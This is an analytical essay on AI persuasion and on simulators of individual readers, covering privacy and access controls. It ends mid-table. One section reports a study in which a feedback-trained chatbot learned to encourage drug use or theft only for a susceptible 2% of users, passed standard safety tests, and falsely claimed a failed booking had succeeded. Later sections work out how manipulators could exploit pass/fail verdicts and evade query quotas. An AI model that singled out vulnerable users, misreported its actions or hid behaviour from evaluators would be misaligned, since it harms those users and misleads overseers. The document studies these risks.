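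Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether having personal data about someone helps to persuade them in conversation. They paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another participant for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

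The study measured the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. Compared with human opponents who had no personal data, GPT-4 with the data raised these odds by 81.2%. The shift in opinion was smaller than this percentage may suggest, at 0.36 points on the five-point scale in a simpler analysis. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, and human opponents with the data lowered them by 15.7%, but each of these last two differences could be due to chance.

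*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion, inferred from an earlier version of the study that personalisation was crucial to GPT-4's performance, because GPT-4 had significantly outperformed people only when it had the data. But this doesn't show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, which requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data.

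The published paper reported this comparison as significant (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues withdrew that result because of a calculation error and gave a corrected P-value of 0.07. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The experiment was too small to determine whether personal data gave GPT-4 a large advantage or none.

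Two other studies found little benefit from personalisation. In the first, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, most of the AI messages and conversations changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither microtargeting nor interaction demonstrably improved on one general message. The second, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 LLMs in experiments with 76,977 people.

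### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare personalised messages with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, accurately targeted messages gained 1.7 points more than falsely targeted ones but 1.4 points less than general ones. Neither difference was significant, but the apparent value of personal data is positive in the first comparison and negative in the second. Tappin and colleagues used a stricter comparison, testing targeting against the best of many tested adverts. Hackenburg and Margetts call their general message the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote it on request, and nobody had selected it from a set of tested messages.

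The type of data probably also matters. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their result for demographic data does not show that personalisation is ineffective. Knowing that someone is 45 and has a degree is little help in predicting which argument will move them, and knowing their personality may help more. How a persuader uses the data could matter too. Tappin and colleagues learned from thousands of measured responses which advert suited whom, while GPT-4 had to guess from a profile. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it tended to write one sentence for each trait instead of combining them into a single appeal.

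Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that personalisation may help more in a conversation than in a single message. A persuader could use the data to choose an opening argument and then adapt to the reply. But a persuader who starts with no data can also learn a person's concerns from the conversation, which could make the data less valuable. The experiments on conversations do not settle which effect is larger.

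On current evidence, a message tailored to a short demographic profile is, on average, little more persuasive than a good general one. This is weaker evidence about models of one particular reader, because none of these experiments simulated an identified person's response to many texts and then sent that person the highest-scoring one. There is also little research on personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly implemented it.

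### A small average can hide a large effect on a few people

Using personal data to tailor messages can do harm even when the average gain in persuasion is small. Suppose a personalised message changes the opinions of 1% of readers by 20 points more than a general message would, and has the same effect as the general message on everyone else. The average gain is 0.2 points. Hackenburg and Margetts' reported P-value implies a standard error of about 1.1 points for the difference between targeted and general messages, so their experiment could not have detected a gain that small.

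They did compare groups by gender, education, politics and religion, and found no significant differences in the effect of targeting. People aged 46 or over were significantly more persuaded by targeted messages than younger people were. But these groups are broad, and people with a vulnerability such as a recent bereavement or a gambling problem could be spread across all of them.

Someone who wants to exploit such people doesn't need an advantage over the average reader. A fraudster can make a living from a few victims, whereas a political campaign needs many votes. A model of an individual reader is useful to the fraudster mainly for finding the people worth approaching.

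### Training that singles out susceptible users

A chatbot can learn to find susceptible people without anyone instructing it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small LLM, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, it acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. It read a description of the user and their message, then replied. Another copy of the model played the user and rated the reply, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings over several rounds.

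When all the users approved of encouragement, the chatbot soon learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. Williams and colleagues then made the population more realistic by having most users approve of sound advice, while as few as 2% still rewarded encouragement. The descriptions of this minority implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could earn the highest average rating only by treating the two groups differently. It learned to do this even when the descriptions did not reveal that the 2% were gullible, so it could use other cues to tell the groups apart.

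Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of behaviour in two ways. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another LLM remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a separate setting, where the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, it originally learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but with the filter it learned to talk users out of booking.

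All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful replies, so it can't show how many real users would do so. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough. The chatbot in the divided population needed only one reply to exploit a user, so the experiment also doesn't show whether it could learn a longer strategy like the trustee's in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game.

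### What averages miss in safety tests

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2% of the therapy users had rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot scored no worse than before training. The models trained with extra safety examples looked safer on the tests but still gave harmful advice in the therapy setting.

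Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 90% of conversations with a susceptible 2% of users, and in 0.1% of conversations with everyone else. A test whose prompts contain no sign of susceptibility would measure a rate of about 0.1%. A test on a representative sample of users would measure an average of 1.9%, which doesn't show that about 95% of the harm falls on the susceptible group. A chatbot that harmed 1.9% of users at random would get the same score.

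Developers could report results for each group separately, but this requires much larger samples. Showing that the risk to susceptible users is at most 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 of them. If they make up 2% of the population, a random sample would have to include about 150,000 people. Recruiting susceptible users directly would be cheaper, but developers would have to know which trait made them susceptible, and would expose vulnerable people to advice that might hurt them.

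Another test is to repeat a conversation and change only the description of the user. Williams and colleagues did this with pairs of otherwise identical users, and the chatbot's replies and written reasoning changed with the user's traits. This test needs no vulnerable volunteers, but it can reveal only differences linked to traits the tester thinks to vary.

An LLM judge could recognise the openly harmful advice in the therapy setting, but it was less reliable with subtler manipulation. The judge also needed conversations like those used in training, because others might lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. The company that trained the chatbot has those conversations, but an outside tester usually does not. Simulated vulnerable readers could supply more test cases if they responded as real vulnerable people do, but checking that would require data about such people.

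## The privacy cost of modelling particular readers

A certifier could keep the reply about wine from someone who has recently given up drinking only if it had that information, which many people hide from their employer and some hide from their family. Modelling individuals therefore reduces their privacy, starting when the operator collects their data. They lose more privacy when the simulator infers traits they never mentioned, when the operator keeps the model, and when other people see its results.

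### Collecting the data

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the individual models of 1,052 Americans mentioned earlier. They first released the study as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and later reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, an LLM from Anthropic. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants also completed surveys of their attitudes and personality and played economic games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games, which showed how consistently each person answered.

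Claude then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, on each person's behalf. The researchers had removed the person's own answers to those questions from its input.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the participant's |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
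| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Participants matched only 79.5% of their own earlier answers, so Claude was about 87% as accurate as they were when given an interview, and about 76% when given demographics. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that demographics alone gave about 70% in the original version of the study, compared with the 85% from interviews reported earlier. Demographics alone did little better than guessing the most common answer, so nearly all the accuracy about individuals came from the more personal material.

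When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This means an operator could collect less from each person, but also that about 1,300 of a person's words may be enough to build a fairly good model.

The extra data did not help to predict what people did with money in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. A certifier has to predict actions as well as opinions, so it could collect very personal data and still miss the harm it was looking for.

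The participants gave informed consent, and researchers may use their data only for academic work. But one interview question invited them to discuss the arrests of relatives and friends, who had not consented. A chatbot company also has less need for interviews, because it already has its users' conversations. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), 766 people donated 187,093 conversations with ChatGPT. An LLM labelled 16,618 of these as being about health and 6,639 as about mental health, an average of about 22 and 9 per person.

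### Inferring what people never said

People also reveal facts about themselves without meaning to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complained online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 correctly concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

Researchers tested nine LLMs on comments by 520 users of Reddit, a discussion site. The models had to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' own answer 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. It cost about 1/100 as much as human readers and took about 1/240 of the time. The researchers chose their answers by reading the same comments, with help from forum names and web searches, so the score measures agreement with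 careful human readers, not with facts the users had confirmed.

Removing obvious clues gave limited protection. After a commercial tool deleted every place name it detected, GPT-4 still inferred the writer's location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Staab and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a friendly chatbot with a secret instruction to find out where users lived, their age and their sex. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal these details, but the chatbot guessed correctly in 59% of cases. An operator that wanted better models of its individual customers could use the same method on them.

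A later paper, *GraphProfiler* (2026), presents a profiling system that also identifies the posts behind each inference. It was right 86.7% of the time on synthetic profiles and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit posts. Deleting the posts it cited reduced its success much more than deleting the same number at random, so users who knew which posts to remove could protect themselves by deleting a few. Writing under a false name is no longer reliable protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that publicly available models can link pseudonymous accounts to real identities, using steps that each look like harmless searching or summarising.

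A certifier needs to know about readers' vulnerabilities, which are more private than their locations. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the closest existing tool, Chiron, in November 2026. Chiron was built for scientific research, to measure psychological traits, predict individuals' answers and simulate whole populations. It is based on an openly available Qwen model and reads a person's posts, essays or questionnaire answers. A separate component then converts the model's internal representation of the person into scores for 109 traits, including depression, anxiety, self-esteem and impulse control. Chiron uses this component because LLMs tend to flatter people and make them look too similar when they write the scores themselves.

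In tests on nine traits, Chiron's scores correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for general LLMs. It correctly predicted 50.4% of individuals' withheld answers, compared with 39% to 42% for three leading LLMs. It also made smaller errors in estimating the size of effects, the kind of error that makes current simulators unsuitable for certification. Across 25 effects from experiments it had not trained on, its average error was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for the leading LLMs.

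A correlation of 0.39 is too weak to show that a particular person is depressed, but it would help someone find depressed people in a large population. Suppose inferred and true scores are jointly normal, and a manipulator picks the 1% of people with the highest inferred scores. About 40% of them would be among the most depressed tenth of the population, compared with 10% of people picked at random. Ye and colleagues rule out unauthorised profiling, but their training data include tweets paired with the question of which mental health condition the writer has. A certifier looking for vulnerable readers would ask much the same question.

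### Stored models and shadow twins

An operator that has built a model of one person can reuse it for purposes that person never considered. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, Diego, whose clinic simulates how he would react to changes in his treatment for depression. An insurer could later use the same model to estimate whether he will follow his treatment. The model may also go out of date as Diego changes, or be trusted over what he says himself. If he says that involving his family would be harmful and the model predicts that it would help, his therapist has to decide which to believe.

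A shadow twin is a model of how a particular person thinks, built without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. Its maker could draw on purchased data, workplace monitoring, school records, platform logs or information from other people. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that a main reason to build one is to influence the person more effectively.

Refusing consent may not prevent a shadow twin. If a patient named Diego declines an interview, other organisations still have the data they already hold about him. The twin's maker can also fill gaps with a model of similar patients who did agree, and treat its predictions as facts about Diego.

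Results from Park and colleagues suggest that the second method is weak on its own. They trained an open-weight LLM on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. It predicted a new person's answers correctly 62.2% of the time from demographics alone, and 75.2% of the time when it also had that person's interview and surveys. Refusal therefore still protects someone if little else is known about them. It protects them much less if they have posted thousands of words online, although posts may be less informative than an interview about someone's life.

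### What a verdict reveals

A certifier that keeps its data secret can still reveal it through its verdicts. Suppose a casino submits a promotional text and asks whether it is safe for a particular reader. The certifier rejects the text for 90% of people with a gambling addiction and 5% of everyone else, and 2% of the population has the addiction.

Out of 10,000 people, 200 have the addiction and the text fails for 180 of them. It also fails for 490 of the other 9,800. Of the 670 people for whom it fails, 180 have the addiction, so a failed verdict raises the probability from 2% to about 27%:

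P(addiction | fail) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The casino learns this without seeing a score or any of the reader's data. If it submits a second text with the same failure rates and independent errors, and both texts fail, the probability that the reader is an addict rises to about 87%. A casino that checked all 10,000 people once would have a list of 670 names that included nine tenths of the addicts. The other 490 people on the list would be wrongly suspected of addiction.

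The operator could hide the verdict by silently replacing a failed text with a safer one, but the replacement may itself reveal private information about the reader. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar leak in AI assistants that write to other people on a user's behalf. When an assistant books a hotel room and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, the hotel's staff can guess that the user has diabetes.

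Researchers gave assistants the records of invented users, each with one of ten sensitive attributes, such as pregnancy, a religion or financial trouble. A separate LLM then read the replies and tried to guess the attribute. When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five models named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. But in 16% to 25% of cases, at least one of five sampled replies let the LLM guess it within three attempts. That range is after subtracting correct guesses made when the records held no sensitive attribute. The users and recipients were all simulated, and people might guess less well than the LLM. Still, a system instructed not to mention a vulnerability can reveal it by adapting its replies to it.

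### Local models, group certificates and deletion

A model of an individual reader could run on that reader's own phone or laptop, so that the operator never receives the data. These devices may soon be powerful enough. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that runs on a laptop, though it simulates groups. But if the phone rejects a chatbot's reply and requests another, the chatbot company can infer that the first was rejected. The company could avoid this by always sending several replies and letting the phone choose one without reporting back. The reader would still have to trust the software, and anyone who could unlock the phone might be able to read the model.

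Certifying a text for groups of readers avoids the need to model individuals. The certifier might declare a text safe for adults in general but not for people recovering from an addiction, and readers would decide which certificate applied to them. The European simulator was built without interviews or individual training records, and it predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, with half credit when it predicted no difference. However, the kind of opinion survey it was tested on seldom identifies groups as specific as recovering gamblers. A group certificate also can't help readers who don't recognise their problem, and it loses its privacy advantage once the operator starts to guess who belongs to each group.

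Deletion works best when the model is only a file about the person. In the main simulations by Park and colleagues, Claude read a person's transcript and answered as that person, so deleting the transcript and its copies would end the simulation. Training a model on the transcript changes the model's parameters, and deleting the transcript doesn't undo those changes. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) reviews attacks that can determine whether a record was in a model's training data, and others that recover training text word for word, including personal information. Deletion also can't erase what someone has already learned from a verdict, or stop anyone from rebuilding the model from public posts.

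### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a calculation can depend on any one person's data. Let D be a set of records and D′ the same set with one person's record changed. A randomised procedure M satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number λ, which textbooks usually write as ε, is the privacy loss. If λ is 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Researchers usually enforce this limit by adding random noise. Adding noise works well for averages over many people, because the noise needed to hide one person hardly affects an average over 100,000 people.

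A verdict about one reader doesn't hide that reader's record among other people's. The verdict is useful because it depends on this record, but the formula limits that dependence. In the gambling example, the text fails for 5% of people without the addiction. With λ at 0.1, it could fail for at most 5.5% of people with the addiction, so the certifier would send the text to nearly all of them.

To let the text fail for 90% of one group and 5% of the other, the operator would have to accept a λ of at least 2.9, since e^2.9 is about 18. A failed verdict would then multiply the odds that a reader has the addiction by 18. The verdict's usefulness to the reader and what it reveals to the casino both depend on this ratio, so adding noise can't reduce one without reducing the other.

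Joint differential privacy relaxes the requirement by treating the person's own result differently. Let M₋ᵢ be all the outputs except the one that person i receives, and let D and D′ differ only in that person's record. The condition becomes:

P(M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ × P(M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S)

A reader's own verdict can now depend on their data as much as necessary, provided that other readers' verdicts hardly depend on it. An operator could meet this condition by training one shared simulator with ordinary differential privacy, then combining it with each reader's data to produce that reader's verdict. Even if all the other readers pooled their verdicts, they would learn little about the remaining reader.

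The guarantee fails if the casino sees the reader's verdict, because the definition assumes that only the reader receives it. The guarantee also doesn't restrict what the operator can look at, unless the final step happens on the reader's device. Neither form of differential privacy prevents shadow twins. If a simulator learns from volunteers that people who ask for loans late at night often have a gambling problem, anyone can apply that pattern to a person who refused to take part.

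### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on personal data, covers any information about an identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, for instance by predicting their health, interests or behaviour. A simulator of an individual reader fits this definition. The GDPR allows profiling, but the operator needs a legal basis, may use the data only for stated purposes and must collect no more than those purposes require. People have the right to see, correct and erase their data and to object to certain uses.

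Stricter rules apply to special-category data, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The law forbids processing these data unless an exception applies, and for a general chatbot the most likely exception is explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal this kind of information only indirectly. A certifier that inferred a gambling addiction from a reader's messages about money would therefore probably be processing health data, even if the reader had never mentioned gambling.

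Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that agreeing to the use of one's data is different from agreeing to be simulated. Diego might agree to let his clinic use his data without realising that it will test possible conversations on a model of him. Bonagiri and colleagues propose separate permissions for collecting data, building the model, running simulations, acting on the results and sharing them. They also want people to have the right to know that someone is modelling them and to have the model retired.

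Existing rights can be hard to use against a simulator. A person can ask a company to correct a wrong date of birth, but an inferred weakness may exist only as a pattern of numbers inside a model. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and withholding one reply about gambling probably has no such effect. The law does cover shadow twins, and a company that obtains personal data from elsewhere normally has to inform the person, but someone who never receives that notice is unlikely to complain. Protection may be weaker outside Europe, and Staab and colleagues describe US definitions of personal information as less rigorous.

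### Protecting vulnerable readers without listing them

The more reliably a certifier protects vulnerable readers, the more it has to record about who they are. The table compares five ways of handling the casino's text for a million readers, of whom 20,000 have a gambling addiction. It assumes that if readers could switch on a filter themselves, 30% of those with the addiction would and nobody else would.

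| Arrangement | Readers with the addiction who receive the text | Other readers who don't receive it | Readers the operator has flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it to everyone | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold it from everyone | 0 | 980,000 | 0 |
| Readers switch on a filter on their device | 14,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual models held by the operator | 2,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Individual models held on readers' devices | 2,000 | 49,000 | 0 |

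The operator's models protect 12,000 more people with the addiction than a voluntary filter does, but they also create a list of 67,000 people, most of whom don't have it. Readers lose little if a casino advert is withheld from everyone, so the certifier doesn't need models of individuals for this text. The choice is much harder for useful information that is dangerous to a few people, such as how much of a medicine is too much.

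Models on readers' devices look best in the table because they protect as many people as the operator's models without creating a central list. But each device would hold an inference about its owner that the owner might not want to exist, and a reader who had never admitted having the problem could hardly have given informed consent to that inference.

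## Limits on who may query a simulator and what it returns

A manipulator needs access to a simulator to search for persuasive texts. The operator, the organisation that holds the simulator, decides how much access to give. It can publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. It can also keep the weights and return simulated responses on request, or return only averages across many simulated readers. Under verdict-only access, outsiders learn whether a text passes but see no scores or simulated responses. None of these limits stops the operator from misusing the simulator.

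### Four levels of access

When an operator publishes a simulator's weights, researchers can inspect the model, repeat an old study on exactly the same version and keep sensitive texts on their own computers. But nobody can see or limit a manipulator's queries, or recall the model once people have copied it. Access to the weights also lets a manipulator search for effective texts more efficiently, by improving a text in small calculated steps, much as Li and Yin did with explanations.

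If the operator returns simulated responses instead, researchers can't examine how the model produces them, and they depend on the operator to keep old versions available. Park and colleagues mention this problem with Claude Opus 5.5, whose behaviour may change between versions. GPT-4o, an older model, made different errors when simulating the same people. A manipulator can still turn the responses into a score for each text and gain as much from selecting the best text as they would by scoring the same texts with the weights. But the operator sees the queries and can refuse them.

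An operator that returns only aggregate results might report the average change in distrust among 1,000 simulated patients. An honest user then can't see harm to a small group, such as the recovering drinkers in the wine example. The restriction doesn't hinder a manipulator who wants one message for everybody, because the average effect is all they need to choose it. It does much more to hinder someone who wants to tailor a message to one reader, or to find the few people whom a fraud would work on.

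Honest users lose the most when a simulator returns only verdicts. A writer whose leaflet fails doesn't learn how close it was to the limit or whom it might hurt. Ashokkumar and colleagues assessed simulators for piloting studies, choosing interventions and identifying results that need replication, all of which need predicted effects. Outside researchers also couldn't compare predictions with measured effects on people, so they would have to trust the operator's claims about accuracy. Manipulators lose a lot too, because verdicts cover only what the certifier counts as harm. However, the herbal remedy company could still look for texts that fail.

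### Searching with verdicts alone

Suppose a certifier with r = 0.5 checks answers about blood pressure tablets, and the answers' effects on patients' distrust have a standard deviation of 2 points. The certifier returns only "pass" or "fail", and it fails the 2% of answers with the highest predicted harm. A manipulator who wants to raise distrust submits answers at random until one fails, then sends that answer to patients.

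This takes 50 queries on average, because 1 text in 50 fails. A text is in the top 2% if its prediction is at least 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, and the texts above that line have an average standard score of 2.42. The failing text therefore has an expected effect of:

r × σ × 2.42 = 0.5 × 2 × 2.42 ≈ 2.4 points

A manipulator who could see the scores of 1,000 texts would gain 3.2 points by sending the top one. Hiding the scores removes only about a quarter of that gain.

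Even that loss may be temporary. A manipulator who submits all 1,000 texts learns that about 20 fail, but not which is the most harmful. If the manipulator can then measure the effects of ten of those failures perfectly in an A/B test, the best of the ten has an expected effect of about 5.1 points, compared with 5.3 points if the ten had been picked by their scores.

How much a failure reveals depends on how rare failures are.

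| Texts that fail | Average queries to find one | Expected effect of a failing text |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 0.1 points |
| 20% | 5 | 1.4 points |
| 2% | 50 | 2.4 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.4 points |

The top row matches the earlier certifier that had to refuse 97% of answers to keep the risk within its limit. A manipulator learns almost nothing from its failures, but few people would want to use it. A more permissive certifier serves honest users better, but each failure also helps a manipulator more. In the bottom row, the manipulator does slightly better than by choosing the top-scored of exactly 1,000 texts, because the search continues until a text fails, however long that takes.

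A better simulator also makes each verdict more useful to a manipulator. If r is 0.9 and 2% of texts fail, a failing text has an expected effect of 4.4 points, which is more than the 3.2 points a manipulator could gain by seeing all 1,000 scores from a general LLM with r = 0.5. Hiding a good simulator's scores makes it less useful for manipulation, but doesn't make it useless.

### Query quotas

The operator could also limit the number of queries each user makes. The table shows the expected gain at r = 0.5 if 2% of texts fail and a manipulator who finds no failing text sends one of the others at random.

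| Queries allowed | Gain with scores | Gain with verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 50 | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |

A small quota works much better when the operator also hides the scores and returns only pass-or-fail verdicts. A user who sees scores can always pick the best of ten texts, but ten verdicts include a failure only about 18% of the time. Quotas would also make it hard to train another model against the simulator, because no reasonable quota would allow as much training as Dezfouli and colleagues gave their adversary.

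A manipulator could get around a quota by opening several accounts, or by using a weaker model to choose which texts to submit. Suppose they rank 1,000 texts with a general LLM whose r is 0.5, then submit the top ten to a certifier whose r is 0.9. If the two models make independent errors, about 17% of the submitted texts fail, compared with 2% without the ranking. The chance of finding at least one failure rises from 18% to about 84%, and a text that fails has an expected effect of nearly 5 points. In practice the models' errors would probably overlap, making the ranking less effective, but the quota would still provide less protection than it appears to.

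An outsider who can make many queries may also be able to approximate the simulator and then search the approximation without any limit. An operator therefore has a reason to limit a user's total queries over months as well as per day. Approximating the simulator should take more queries if it returns only a verdict, because a verdict contains less information than a score.

Honest users also differ in how many queries they need. A charity testing one leaflet might need five, while a company that certifies every reply from a popular chatbot might need millions a day. A quota that suited the charity would be useless to the company, so the operator would have to set different quotas for different users and would need some basis for deciding who gets which.

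### Logs and vetted users

A log of who submitted what is one source of evidence. A manipulator's log may look unusual, for example with dozens of versions of one alarming claim and no attempt to correct those that fail. But about 18% of honest users who submit ten texts will also have at least one failure, so a single failure isn't suspicious, and a manipulator can stop after one. A researcher who studies health misinformation would look far more suspicious than a careful manipulator.

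Logs are more useful after a harmful campaign is discovered. An investigator could search them for the campaign's text and find out who submitted it. The risk of being identified might deter a registered company, though not a fraudster using a stolen identity. The logs would also contain private drafts and descriptions of readers, so keeping them for years would reduce privacy.

Vetting users before giving them access would make logs more reliable and extra accounts harder to open. But it is easier to check who someone is than what they intend to do. The herbal remedy company might pass, because it is a real business with a plausible reason to check its leaflets. Staff at an approved organisation can also share their access or use it for something else. A student or a small charity may find the application harder than a large advertising firm would.

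Park and colleagues created two levels of access to their simulations of about 1,000 Americans, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Scientists can freely use the combined responses to specific tasks, but they need special permission to use individual responses for open-ended research. The arrangement is meant to protect the participants' privacy while allowing further research.

The free level also happens to be of little use to a manipulator, because combined responses to specific tasks don't show how people would respond to a newly written message. It is therefore much safer than a service that returns an average for any text a user submits. An operator could publish evidence of its simulator's accuracy in the same way, by releasing predictions for a fixed set of messages alongside the effects measured on people.

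Publishing only summary results can protect each participant, but those results can still help others build a simulator of the population. Ye and colleagues wanted to train Chiron on experiments, but most published studies report only summaries such as averages, spreads and effect sizes. They therefore created virtual respondents whose answers matched the published results of 63 studies, and trained Chiron on these virtual respondents.

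### Verdicts only on text about to be released

Another option is to give verdicts only on text that is about to be sent. A chatbot company would run the certifier on each reply inside its own system and offer no separate service for checking drafts. If a reply failed, the system would write another, and the user would see only the one that passed.

The operator could require outside publishers to publish every text that passes. If 2% of a manipulator's texts fail, the manipulator would have to publish 49 harmless texts on average before finding a failing one. This would be expensive for a newspaper but cost almost nothing on a website that nobody reads, so the operator would have to check that each text reached a real audience. Honest writers could no longer test early drafts, so a charity might discover a problem only after finishing its leaflet.

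The rule also can't stop a manipulator from posting a failed text on a platform that doesn't use the certifier, or from sending it by email. Even inside a chatbot, a user might learn something by asking the system to repeat a text and seeing whether it does. Still, this arrangement suits chatbots better than the other arrangements do, because the company can check every reply without giving outsiders direct access to the simulator.

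### Refusing to simulate harmful messages

An operator could also decide what to return based on the message itself. The 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues proposed "second-order" guardrails, which would stop an LLM from simulating how people respond to harmful content. Ordinary guardrails are meant to stop it from writing such content. The second-order guardrails would cover a request to rank anti-vaccination posts, for example, but would exempt groups such as researchers and content moderators.

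The exemptions are essential, because moderators may need the same ranking to protect people. A certifier also has to simulate responses to harmful texts to be able to reject them. The operator would therefore have to exempt its own certifier, and the guardrail would consist of vetting the people who use the simulator for anything else.

A filter that blocks harmful messages would miss manipulation that starts from harmless-looking ones. A political campaign looking for its most effective slogan, or a casino looking for its most tempting welcome offer, may submit nothing that the filter would flag. Refusing all requests to compare persuasive messages would block these uses, but it would also stop a hospital from using the simulator to choose the clearest reminder about a vaccination appointment.

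Commercial models already refuse some requests to simulate or assess people. In Ye and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol refused 127 requests to infer psychological traits from people's writing, even after retries. It also refused 60 requests to predict individuals' answers in a test with 4,767 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 98 requests in a test that called for 4,277 simulated participants. These refusals inconvenienced honest researchers but were too rare to prevent their research. A filter this permissive would not stop a manipulator who could drop the few texts the model refused to assess.

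### Licences and warnings on published simulators

Some developers publish their simulators and rely on licences and warnings to prevent misuse. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets to imitate how people talk, argue, judge and make decisions. They released the model's weights, and they warn that people could use such models to impersonate others, produce tailored manipulative dialogue at scale, or make products more engaging at the expense of users' welfare. Their safeguards include research-oriented licences, a list of discouraged uses and a reminder to label the model's output as synthetic.

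In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) modelled 244 psychological patterns, including conformity and obedience to authority. They trained two LLMs on invented conversations between characters who show several of these patterns at once, and made the data, code and weights public. They acknowledge that a model that simulates these patterns well may also be better at exploiting them. They advise against using such a model for political messaging, automated negotiation or manipulating customers, and recommend monitoring for misuse.

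Ye and colleagues limit the use of their model, Chiron, to scientific research, and their paper links to the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They rule out unauthorised profiling, covert surveillance and important automated decisions about jobs, credit, insurance or medical diagnoses. They also warn that inferring people's dispositions could enable targeted persuasion. To address this risk, they call for human oversight and safeguards against manipulation, which is a weaker demand than their ban on unauthorised profiling.

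These terms may influence companies that fear lawsuits or bad publicity, and they can give a university or a model-hosting site grounds to act against a user who breaks them. But the developers can't see what someone does with the weights after downloading them. Wang and colleagues' advice on monitoring has the same weakness, because whoever runs a private copy would have to do the monitoring, and a manipulator will not report their own misuse.

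It is unclear how much these models would help a manipulator. Wang and colleagues scored theirs on whether characters in invented scenarios behaved as psychological theory predicts, rather than on predicting how real readers respond to a text. Zhou and colleagues' tests cover conversation, role-play and reasoning about other people's beliefs, among other skills. None of these scores is the r in the formula for the selection gain.

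### What open-weight models already allow

The main objection to access controls is that manipulators don't need the operator's simulator. They can rank messages privately with the open-weight models that did well in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, and a quota or guardrail on a certifier doesn't affect those models. Controls can only deny manipulators the advantage of a better simulator.

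The size of that advantage depends on how good the open models are. The table assumes that the operator's simulator has r = 0.9 and that a manipulator can score 1,000 texts with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Open model's correlation, r | Gain from the open model | Extra gain from the operator's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 points | 2.6 points |
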